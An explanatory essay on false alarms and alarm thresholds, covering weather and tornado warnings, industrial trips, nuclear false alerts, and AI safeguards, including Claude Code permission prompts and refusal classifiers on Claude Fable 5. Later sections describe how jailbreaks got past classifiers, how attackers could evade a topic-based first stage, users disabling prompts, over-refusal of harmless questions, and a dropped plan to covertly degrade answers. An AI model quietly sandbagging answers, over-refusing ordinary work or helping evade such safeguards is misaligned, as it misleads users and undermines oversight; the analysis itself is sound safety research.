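| Threshold for advising salt | Nights with advice to salt | Freezes caught, out of 18 | Share of alarms that were false | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and percentage |
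|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 18 | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 16 | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 12 | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 7 | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

Someone who always followed the advice at the 20% threshold would have had an expected cost of $920 a night. Students who received no advice averaged $1,084, and those who received the advice that produced the most false alarms, without a percentage, did no better.

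Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions, although forecasters have proposed small increases to make people trust the warnings more. Adding the percentage at the 20% threshold improved both decisions and compliance, and closed almost half of the gap to $920. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) published the same findings in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*.

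This is a limited test of the cry-wolf effect because the share of false alarms varied only from 53% to 68%, so it doesn't show how people would respond if 98% were false. It does show that greater trust doesn't always bring greater compliance. Among the groups that got advice, those with the 40% threshold trusted the forecasts most, on average, but were among the least likely to follow the advice. Surveys of how much people trust an alarm may therefore not reliably predict what they will do when it sounds.

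Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a clearer effect, though practice could offset it. Their 240 students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. In one version, protection cost 75 tokens and the chance of a loss averaged 50%, so taking the risk was the sensible default. When a forecast justified paying, students paid 62% of the time if they saw only a recommendation and 88% of the time if they saw only the probability.

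Each wrong forecast made students less willing to depart from their default the next time, and the drop was more than 50% larger for bare recommendations. But students also learned from practice, and their response to such forecasts did not fall over the 100 rounds. In a second study, Bolton and Katok explained to some students how the game worked out its recommendations. The explanation helped very little, and LeClerc found the same with the salting advice.

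### Alarms with more than one level

An alarm can include a percentage to tell people how seriously to take it. A likelihood alarm uses a few levels instead, such as an amber light for a possible danger and a red one for a probable danger. Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed likelihood alarms in 1988. Manzey and colleagues report later work in which these alarms significantly improved decisions when people had no other information.

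If the d′ = 2 detector kept its low cutoff but showed red for scores of at least 3 and amber for the rest, about 54% of red alarms would be real, compared with 1.5% of amber ones. People who responded to each colour in proportion to how often its alarms were real would avert about 10% of the harm, compared with 1.7% when every alarm looked the same. The best single cutoff would avert about as much, but with two colours, people who had time could also check the amber alarms.

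The weakness of this design is that 84% of the dangers the detector catches show up as amber. If people learn to ignore amber, they won't respond to most of those dangers, despite the low threshold. Where misses are very harmful and nobody can check the alarm, Manzey and colleagues would require people to respond every time, as pilots do when a collision alarm sounds. If more than half the alarms are real, they would automate the response.

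### Permission prompts for an AI agent

AI coding agents have revived the problem of frequent false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Code writes software and runs commands on a user's computer, and in manual mode it asks for permission before running many of those commands. Each request works as an alarm with a very low threshold. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the requests.

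Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no harmful effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six cases it allowed one that the tester had refused.

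Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like a cry-wolf effect, but it explains only a small part of the failure, because about 83% of testers approved the command even near the start. Some may already have had a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work. Others may not have understood the command or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers.

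The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. Testers had none of their own files to lose, which would make them careless, but they knew they were being evaluated, which would make them careful. Anthropic was also studying its own product just before making auto mode the default. The comparison leaves out false alarms too, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. (Auto mode is nothing like that. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for an earlier version on its own employees' work.)

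Data from real sessions support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the sessions, and users who choose manual approval may be doing different work.

An independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), found people much more alert to agents that went beyond what the user wanted. When the system asked about each action, participants refused about 60% of the actions that overreached (they approved 96 of 238, or 40.3%). That analysis was exploratory and used only seven different actions, but it shows that 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on human attention. Claude Code's users reject 39%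 of the plans it shows them before starting work. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to understand, although people may also reject a plan because they dislike it.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he points out that it still let through 11% of the planted commands. He also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about how well it resists attackers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment compares a classifier with people clicking through prompts, and a careful expert who reviews three commands a day might do much better than either.

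### Triggers that act by themselves

A refusal trigger or an automatic stop takes effect without a human response, so habituation doesn't weaken it and the break-even probability no longer has a floor. But this holds only while the trigger is switched on, and people who can no longer ignore an alarm may disable it or find a way around it.

Some users of AI agents already turn off permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Software that learns from past approvals could start skipping prompts without being asked, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather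 than what the user wants.

None of these experiments measured how many wrong blocks people will accept before they turn off an automatic trigger, so it is unclear how far the results apply to such triggers. An automatic trigger should annoy people less than a prompt for each command, because it doesn't interrupt them when it lets a harmless action pass. But a wrong block can stop their work, while a prompt takes one click. If a trigger caught 89% of dangers while it was on, and people switched it off in a quarter of sessions, it would catch about 67% overall, assuming those sessions were no riskier than the rest. They probably would be riskier, because the trigger most often blocks people who work near the boundary of what it allows.

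Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three automatic blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. This keeps a series of false alarms from ending the job, but the user may then have to make decisions late in a long session, when testers in Anthropic's experiment caught about one dangerous command in 20.

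## The operating record of alarms, warnings and automatic trips

Engineers who build automatic shutdowns usually install several sensors and have the system stop the plant when a set number of them detect a problem. They do this to avoid relying on a tired person to sort real alarms from false ones, and to avoid having to choose between risking an explosion and repeatedly stopping the plant for no reason.

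### Voting among sensors

Suppose a chemical reactor has pressure sensors that can each signal for a shutdown. Each sensor misses a dangerous pressure 1% of the time and signals for a shutdown on 1% of checks at normal pressure. Engineers call an unnecessary automatic shutdown a spurious trip.

A plant with two sensors can be set to stop when either one signals a trip ("one of two"). It then misses an event only if both sensors miss it, which happens 0.01% of the time if they fail independently. But either sensor can cause a spurious trip, so those rise to about 2%. If the plant stops only when both sensors signal a trip ("two of two"), misses rise to about 2% and spurious trips fall to 0.01%.

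With three sensors, the plant can stop when any two signal danger. An error then requires two sensors to be wrong together, and there are three possible pairs, so both error rates are about 3 × 0.01%, or 0.03%. Both rates are lower than a single sensor's because the extra sensors provide more evidence.

Choosing a voting rule still means choosing a threshold. A shutdown signal from only one of the three sensors is 99 times as likely at normal pressure as at dangerous pressure. If 1% of checks occur at dangerous pressure, stopping on a lone signal is worthwhile only when a miss is more than about 9,800 times as bad as a spurious trip. Below that ratio, a "two of three" rule is better than "one of three".

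Under the bell-curve model, averaging the three readings would work better than voting. Each sensor has a d′ of about 4.7, and the average of three has a d′ of about 8.1, which would bring both error rates down to 0.003%. However, a broken sensor stuck at a very high reading could push the average over the threshold by itself, while in a vote it counts as only one vote of three.

### When sensors fail together

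All these figures hold only if the sensors fail independently. But a technician may miscalibrate all three, or one flood may short them all out. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The table shows what happens if a tenth of each sensor's errors have a common cause.

| Rule | Misses, independent | Spurious trips, independent | Misses, 10% shared | Spurious trips, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
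| One sensor | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One of two | 0.01% | 2.0% | 0.11% | 1.9% |
| Two of two | 2.0% | 0.01% | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| One of three | 0.0001% | 3.0% | 0.10% | 2.8% |

Because of the shared errors, every rule has an error rate of at least 0.1%. "One of three" misses a thousand times as often as it would if the errors were independent, and a fourth or fifth sensor of the same kind would hardly help. A different kind of sensor, such as one that measures temperature, may help more because fewer things can cause errors in both kinds.

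### Safe states and needless stops

A low threshold for stopping is easiest to defend when the system has a safe state, a condition in which it does no harm and which it can usually reach by stopping. For example, if a gas heater's flame detector detects no flame, closing the gas valve leaves the room cold but with no danger of an explosion.

An aircraft in flight can't reach a safe state by stopping, so a false alarm can be dangerous, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. Its software relied on one sensor at a time and automatically pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the nose was too high. False readings contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree too much, which amounts to "two of two". This design misses more real cases, which is acceptable because the pilots can still lower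 the nose themselves.

Shutting down a nuclear reactor makes it safe only if its cooling equipment keeps working. Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel continues to give off heat. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, as designed, but three cores melted after the tsunami cut off the power needed to cool them.

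Even where a safe state exists, a spurious trip creates safety risks as well as lost production. Stopping and restarting a refinery or a reactor puts equipment through rapid changes of temperature and pressure, and operators have to perform tasks they rarely do. For this reason, American regulators count unplanned reactor shutdowns as a safety indicator, and a plant with too many gets extra inspections.

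This added risk sets a minimum for the break-even probability. If a spurious trip has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an accident as bad as the one it guards against, the minimum is about 0.01%, however severe the accident.

### Smoke alarms and hospital monitors

Plant operators usually need permission to bypass an automatic trip, but anyone can take the battery out of a smoke alarm, and some people do after cooking sets it off. A slightly less sensitive alarm can therefore protect more households if fewer owners disconnect it.

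Raising the threshold would reduce nuisance alarms but delay the warning of a real fire. UL 217, the American test standard for household smoke alarms, now requires a better detector instead. In one of its tests, hamburgers cook under a broiler and the alarm must stay silent until the smoke is fairly thick. The same revision added tests with burning and smouldering polyurethane foam, the filling in many sofas, so a manufacturer can't pass just by making the alarm less sensitive.

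Most alarms from hospital bedside monitors need no action either, though many of them are accurate. If a patient sits up and her heart rate briefly passes the limit, the reading is correct, but by the time a nurse arrives there is nothing to do. If each patient sets off one such alarm every 15 minutes, a nurse with five patients hears 20 an hour.

A hospital can reduce these alarms by adjusting the limits to each patient or by setting the monitor to sound only if the reading stays abnormal for a few seconds. The second method also delays the alarm by a few seconds in a real emergency, which may be acceptable for a slightly low oxygen level but not for a stopped heart.

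### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings have a much better public record. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and that forecasters warn of about seven tornadoes in ten. The country has about 1,200 tornadoes a year. If each tornado they warned of had its own warning, these rates would mean about 840 hits, 360 misses and 2,500 false alarms a year.

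Some of these false alarms were close calls. The weather service counts a warning as false if the tornado strikes outside the warned area or period, or if nobody can confirm that one occurred.

*The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, and values that time at $2.7 billion a year. At $10 million per life, this is equivalent to 270 deaths a year. The estimate counts everyone in a warned area, so the real cost is lower if many people ignored the warnings. Warnings then covered whole counties. Warning only the places near the storm's path reduces the time lost to each false alarm, which justifies a lower threshold for issuing one.

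#### Do false alarms cost lives?

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) looked for a cry-wolf effect in casualty records beginning in 1986. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a higher share of warnings had been false, after controlling for tornado strength, warning lead time and other factors. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), describing this work in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, put the increase in casualties at 29% to 40%.

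This result is important because warnings are meant to prevent deaths and injuries. But casualty records don't show who heard the warning or what they did. Places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. In the Southeast, for example, tornadoes are often brief, which could make them hard to predict, and many people live in mobile homes, which offer little protection. A statistical model can adjust for such differences only if it includes them.

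Trainor and colleagues surveyed people within a month of a severe storm about what they had done. For every ten percentage points added to the share of a county's warnings that were false, the odds that a person took any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter were about 39% lower. If 60% of people would otherwise act, an 18% fall in the odds reduces that to about 55%.

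The people in those counties barely seemed to notice the false alarms. When Trainor and colleagues asked how often false alarms happened in their area, on a scale from one to ten, 65% answered one or two, although more than half of warnings were false in most of the areas. The actual share of false warnings didn't predict people's answers after the researchers controlled for other factors.

This may be partly because people mean different things by "false alarm". About 41% of respondents described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, but 35% described one given without good cause, and some thought of siren tests. People may also get into the habit of responding less, without keeping count of false alarms. Or something else about these counties may reduce both the accuracy of warnings and people's response to them. Trainor and colleagues urge considerable caution about their result.

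Lim and colleagues found no such effect. They surveyed about 4,000 people in 12 southeastern states in 2016 and compared their answers with five years of warnings for their counties. The share of false warnings predicted neither whether people said they had acted after a tornado alert nor how common they thought false alarms were. Respondents guessed 39% on average, while the true average for their counties was about 87%.

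Going by the published estimates, each ten-point rise in the share of false warnings changed the odds of acting by between a 3% fall and a 15% rise in one pair of surveys, and between a 6% fall and a 13% rise in the other. Both ranges include no change but exclude the 18% fall from the earlier study.

The disagreement may have several causes. Lim and colleagues asked people to recall an alert that could have been years old, while the earlier survey asked about a recent storm. The southeastern counties also differed little from one another, since nearly all had a very high share of false warnings. And each county had only about 12 warnings in five years. A county where 13% of warnings were correct in the long run would still have about a one in five chance of seeing 12 false alarms out of 12. Such noise usually makes a real effect look smaller than it is.

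Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. They call this counterintuitive, but it could be that people who sheltered and then saw no tornado remember the false alarm better than people who did not shelter. When the surveys asked how people would respond after a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, although 38% said they would second-guess it. These answers may be a poor guide to how people actually respond.

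#### What forecasters did

American forecasters have nevertheless moved towards fewer false alarms. According to Lim and colleagues, the share of warnings that are false has fallen since 2012, but so have the share of tornadoes that get a warning and the amount of advance notice. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* attributes the change to a higher threshold for warning, with no change in forecasting skill. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms has merit despite the risk of missing storms.

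Whether this was wise depends heavily on which survey is right. Suppose forecasters lowered the threshold again, so that they warned of 77% of tornadoes instead of 70%, and the share of false warnings rose from 75% to 85%. False alarms would roughly double, to about 5,200 a year. If the response rate stayed at 60%, people would act on warnings for 46% of tornadoes instead of 42%. But if it fell to 55%, as Trainor and colleagues' result implies, the figure would still be 42%. The extra 2,700 false alarms would have bought almost nothing. (The rise to 77% and the 60% response rate are assumptions.)

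Forecasters can at least afford to experiment with this threshold, because a false tornado warning mostly wastes people's time.

### False warnings of nuclear attack

A false warning of a nuclear attack could start the war that the warning system is meant to help deter. In June 1980, American command posts twice received false reports of Soviet missiles. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), gave unusually detailed figures on how often the system raised an alarm.

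The system's two main kinds of sensor were satellites, which detected the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars, which then detected the missile itself. Because the two detect different physical effects, something that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. The results went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assessed the warnings, and to other command posts. If anything looked unusual, officers held one of several levels of conference.

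| Stage | What happens | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conference | Duty officers discuss a harmless detection or a change to the sensors | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference on a possible threat | Duty officers assess whether missiles threaten North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference | Senior officers join, and forces take first steps to survive an attack | 4 |
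| Missile attack conference | The president joins | 0, then or earlier |

There were about seven conferences a day. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, and other sources of heat can look like a missile. The first-stage threshold could be very low because a false alarm at that stage led only to a conversation between duty officers.

None of the four threat assessment conferences involved an attack. On 3 October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile from a submarine. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, who afterwards wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. The March 1980 alarm came from real missiles that the Soviet Union had launched for training. The other two alarms, in November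 1979 and June 1980, began in the computers that handled the warnings.

#### November 1979 and June 1980

On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack sent data to NORAD's live warning display. The National Security Archive reports that screens showed 1,400 missiles. The same false attack appeared at other command posts, so the agreement between their screens was not evidence of a real attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that bomber crews boarded their planes, and that after six minutes satellites had not confirmed any missiles.

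The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a well-known story about this alarm from a memoir by Robert Gates, later the secretary of defence. In it, Odom wakes the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and tells him that 2,200 missiles are coming. Brzezinski is a minute from calling the president when Odom reports that it was a mistake. The story should be treated with care because Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and the number doesn't match the 1,400 on the screens.

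On 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. Bomber crews started their engines. The cause was a faulty chip in equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other command posts. To check that the lines worked, NORAD continually sent test messages in the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip was replacing some zeros with twos.

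Within minutes, the officers concluded that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But that type of conference also prompted the Pacific commander's aircraft to prepare for launch, and it took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later, engineers reproduced the fault while trying to find it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

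In both cases, the two kinds of sensor worked correctly, but the error arose later, at a point where one fault could mislead several command posts. This is the common-cause problem again, since a vote among sensors can't correct a message that gets garbled after it leaves them.

NORAD changed the format of the test message and added checks for transmission errors. The Strategic Air Command had required its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack. It now usually required the officer to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors first, which moved its rule from "one of two" voting towards "two of two".

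#### How close the alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war. People had evaluated the data at each stage, and starting the bombers' engines did not commit anyone to an attack. But in 1985 the GAO, which audits the US government, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

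These judgements differ partly because they concern different actions. For starting the engines, a needless alert wastes some fuel and sleep, while a missed attack could destroy the bombers on the ground, so a low threshold makes sense. For launching missiles, F is the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake, and M is only what a launch would save if the attack were real. A launch can't stop missiles already on their way, so it would mainly save the ability to retaliate with weapons that would otherwise be lost. If F is four times M, nobody should launch unless the probability of an attack is above 80%.

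Defenders of rapid launch could reply that threatening to fire at once helps deter an attack. That is a reason to want an enemy to believe the threat, but a much weaker reason to carry it out on doubtful evidence.

A single alarm leaves the probability of a real attack far below 80%. Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months is about one every 137 days. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an invented figure, and that the system would certainly detect it. The odds that such an alarm is real are then about 1 to 7,300. To reach the 80% needed to justify a launch, further evidence would have to be about 29,000 times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm.

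In a crisis, the chance of an attack might be one in 1,000 per day. The same alarm would then have odds of about 1 to 7, and further evidence only 29 times as likely in a real attack as without one would be enough. The political scientist Scott Sagan similarly argues, the National Security Archive reports, that officers might have reacted more dangerously if relations with Moscow had been worse or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. The real training launches of March 1980 came less than three months before the June alarms.

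Each side's precautions can also set off the other side's alarms. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces go on alert and put their own forces on alert in response, and an official would not rule it out. Even starting the bombers' engines therefore not only uses fuel and interrupts sleep but also gives the other side evidence of an attack.

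#### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

At its peak, the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads ready for use at short notice (Podvig 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). On 26 September 1983, during a time of very high tension, its satellite warning system reported a missile from the United States and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he doubted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing (Physics Today, *nuclear false alarm*).

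The first reason relies on a likelihood ratio. Suppose only one real attack in 100 would start with as few as five missiles, but half of all satellite faults would show that few. Seeing just five would then multiply the odds of a fault relative to an attack by 50. However, an enemy who knew about this reasoning could exploit it by starting with five missiles.

The AI Incident Database attributes the alarm to sunlight reflecting off cloud tops, which a satellite misidentified as missile launches. More detectors on the same satellite might have produced the same error. The radars could provide an independent check, but only minutes later, once any missiles had risen above the horizon. Waiting for better evidence uses up the time to act, and missiles from a nearby submarine may leave only a few minutes in total.

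It is uncertain how close this alarm came to causing a war. Petrov's job was to assess the warning. Others would have decided whether to retaliate, and they might also have doubted the warning.

### Disasters that leave no record

A tornado comes whether or not anyone takes shelter, so forecasters can find out afterwards which warnings were right. A successful automatic shutdown prevents the accident, so when a plant stops because the pressure is rising, engineers may never know whether the plant would have exploded or the pressure would have settled by itself. They can estimate from the readings what would have happened, but a company that counts every trip without an accident as spurious will conclude that its threshold is too low.

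Records of false alarms can be incomplete too. NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater that computer or communications faults might produce false warning data two or three times a year, but nobody had kept a count before June 1980. Explanations of false alarms can also be too narrow. The chip behind the June alarms cost 46 cents, but the GAO put the cost of fixing the chip problem, along with the test procedures and facilities, at over $16 million. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, published four years before that figure, attributed the system's wider shortcomings to poor management and unsuitable computers.

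There are too few events to estimate the probability of the worst outcomes precisely. Four threat assessment conferences passed without a war. If each had the same independent chance of causing one, even a 53% chance would produce this record 5% of the time. Using all 147 conferences on possible threats lowers that upper limit to 2% per conference, but with about 98 such conferences a year, a 2% chance would still allow an average of about two wars a year.

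A longer record helps only a little. An early American warning radar mistook echoes from the moon for missiles in 1960, and in the 66 years since, no false alarm has started a nuclear war. By the same 5% standard, this is compatible with a risk of up to 4.4% a year. At that rate, a war would be more likely than not within 16 years. The true risk may be far lower, but the absence of a war can't establish that.

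The hit rate is even harder to measure. Warning systems have detected many real missile launches in tests and training, but no one has seen how they perform in a large attack, when an enemy may be jamming or destroying radars. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether officers could have recognized a real attack if it had followed a burst of false data like the one in June.

Operators can fill some of this gap by simulating attacks, but the false alarm of November 1979 began with such a simulation. In September 1980, NORAD opened a separate test facility with no electrical connection to its live warning system.

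## Refusal classifiers in deployed AI models

A low threshold is easier to defend for a refusal classifier than for a missile warning system, because a false alarm from the classifier usually leaves one person without an answer, while a false missile warning could start a war. Anthropic chose a very low threshold when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That choice grew out of a simpler system from 2025.

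### How a refusal classifier works

AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer anyway. Refusal classifiers work separately from the model and can block an answer it would have given.

To build a refusal classifier, Anthropic starts with written rules about what users may ask for, which allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the rules to generate a large set of invented conversations, which the developers translate into other languages and rewrite in the style of known jailbreaks. They then train a smaller language model on these conversations to score new ones, and choose the score at which it blocks.

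In their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold to block 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with AI models. This effectively caps the false-alarm rate.

Anthropic published its first system of this kind in February 2025. A prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to break it, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the share of conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. In a week-long public contest with 339 participants, one person found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

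### What the refusal rates measure

The January 2026 version flags 0.05% of queries. This figure isn't comparable to the earlier 0.38%, though Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the change as an 87% drop.

The older figure, a rise of 0.38 percentage points, represents 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations and wasn't statistically significant. It also counts conversations, each of which may contain several queries. Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the older design on live traffic, and it refused 0.073% of it. The drop from that rate is about 32%.

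The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the classifier scored real traffic without affecting the answers. The rate's main limitation is that it averages over all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens or malware. It could result from refusing one in 2,000 of every user's queries, or from refusing a large share of the queries from a small group of chemists.

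### Screening in two stages

The newer system adds only about 1% to computing costs because most traffic never reaches its larger classifier. A probe of the model's internal activity, which uses very little compute, checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to that classifier. The system then combines the two scores and blocks about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe sent on.

The probe can have a low threshold because its false alarms use only a little computing time and the user never notices them. The first stage of American missile warning had a low threshold for a similar reason.

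Suppose the probe flags 99% of dangerous exchanges and 5.5% of harmless ones. On the bell-curve model, if the probe worked alone with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it would catch only about 74% of dangers. If the larger classifier confirms 95% of the dangers it receives, the two together catch 94% at that same 0.05%. (The 99% and the 95% are invented.)

The larger classifier checks only what the probe flags, so the probe must miss very few dangers. In an earlier two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of the first classifier, which used less compute, low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. They set the second classifier's threshold using the 0.1% cap on false alarms.

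Combining the probe with the larger classifier also helps because they use different kinds of evidence, and detectors that work differently are less likely to fail together. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other.

Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI also screens in two stages, but starts with the topic. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology, and if it is, a second classifier that uses more compute checks whether it is dangerous. An attacker would have to hide the subject itself to get past the first classifier. However, the second classifier also has to process every harmless conversation about biology, including students' homework.

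### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader classifiers than before. The company judged that the underlying model could give attackers substantial help with hacking and biological research that they couldn't get elsewhere. A small group of organisations that defend computer systems got the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

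When a classifier fired, the request fell back from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user saw a notice. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Fable 5 by training another model on its answers. Most requests about biology or chemistry fell back, whether or not they looked dangerous.

Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. (This isn't comparable with 0.05% of queries, because each query in a session is another chance for a false alarm.) Again, the average doesn't show how much the rate varies. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, though the same question worked soon afterwards.

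Anthropic initially planned for one safeguard to make the model's answers worse, without telling users, when they asked for help developing advanced language models. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called this "shockingly hostile". The day after the launch, Anthropic dropped the plan and made these requests fall back openly as well. Apart from the question of honesty, a hidden block removes the main way a developer learns about false alarms, since users can't report a refusal they don't know about.

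### The safety margin

On 30 June, as Anthropic prepared to restore Fable 5 after a suspension, it explained how it had set the threshold for blocking requests. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the classifiers block harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a further band of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

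A safety margin makes a threshold conservative in the sense used here only if it extends below the break-even probability, because a request that is probably harmless can still have a probability of harm above break-even. Outsiders can't tell whether the margin extends that far without Anthropic's estimates of the probabilities and costs.

The same announcement introduced a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Outside researchers had reported a way around the existing safeguards, and the new classifier blocked it in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more.

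### Fewer fallbacks from August

On 7 August, Anthropic released a retrained biology classifier after consulting internal and external experts and rewriting its rules to describe exempt harmless uses in more detail. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. People asking about symptoms or lab results should now see far fewer fallbacks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, now to the newer Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

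Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The 85% figure may be the August improvement reported again. If it were instead a second 85% cut, only about 2% of the original biology fallbacks would remain.

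An 85% drop in false alarms could come from a better detector or from a higher threshold, and these have opposite effects on safety. In the earlier bell-curve example, the better detector cut false alarms by 86% and also reduced misses. Keeping the weaker detector and raising its threshold until false alarms fell by 85% would have increased misses from 1.6% to 27%.

Anthropic's account suggests that the classifier improved. The company says the new version is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones (those that could serve good or bad purposes), and that it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful requests. But "generally" could cover a wide range of miss rates, and Anthropic published no miss rates from before or after the change.

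### Anthropic's case for strict safeguards

Anthropic mainly argues that misuse could be catastrophic. It reports that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor abilities they couldn't find anywhere else. If so, M is large even excluding the harm that person could have done with a textbook. Dangerous biology can also look just like medicine. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

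The second argument for the safety margin is that it limits the harm from small jailbreaks. Anthropic expects people to find jailbreaks, most of them narrow, and wants someone who gets slightly past the classifier to reach only requests that were probably harmless anyway. This works if attackers can make a request look only a little safer than it is. A wider margin won't stop attackers who can make a weapons question look like homework, but it may still help if it forces them to make more attempts, because Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days and can look for patterns.

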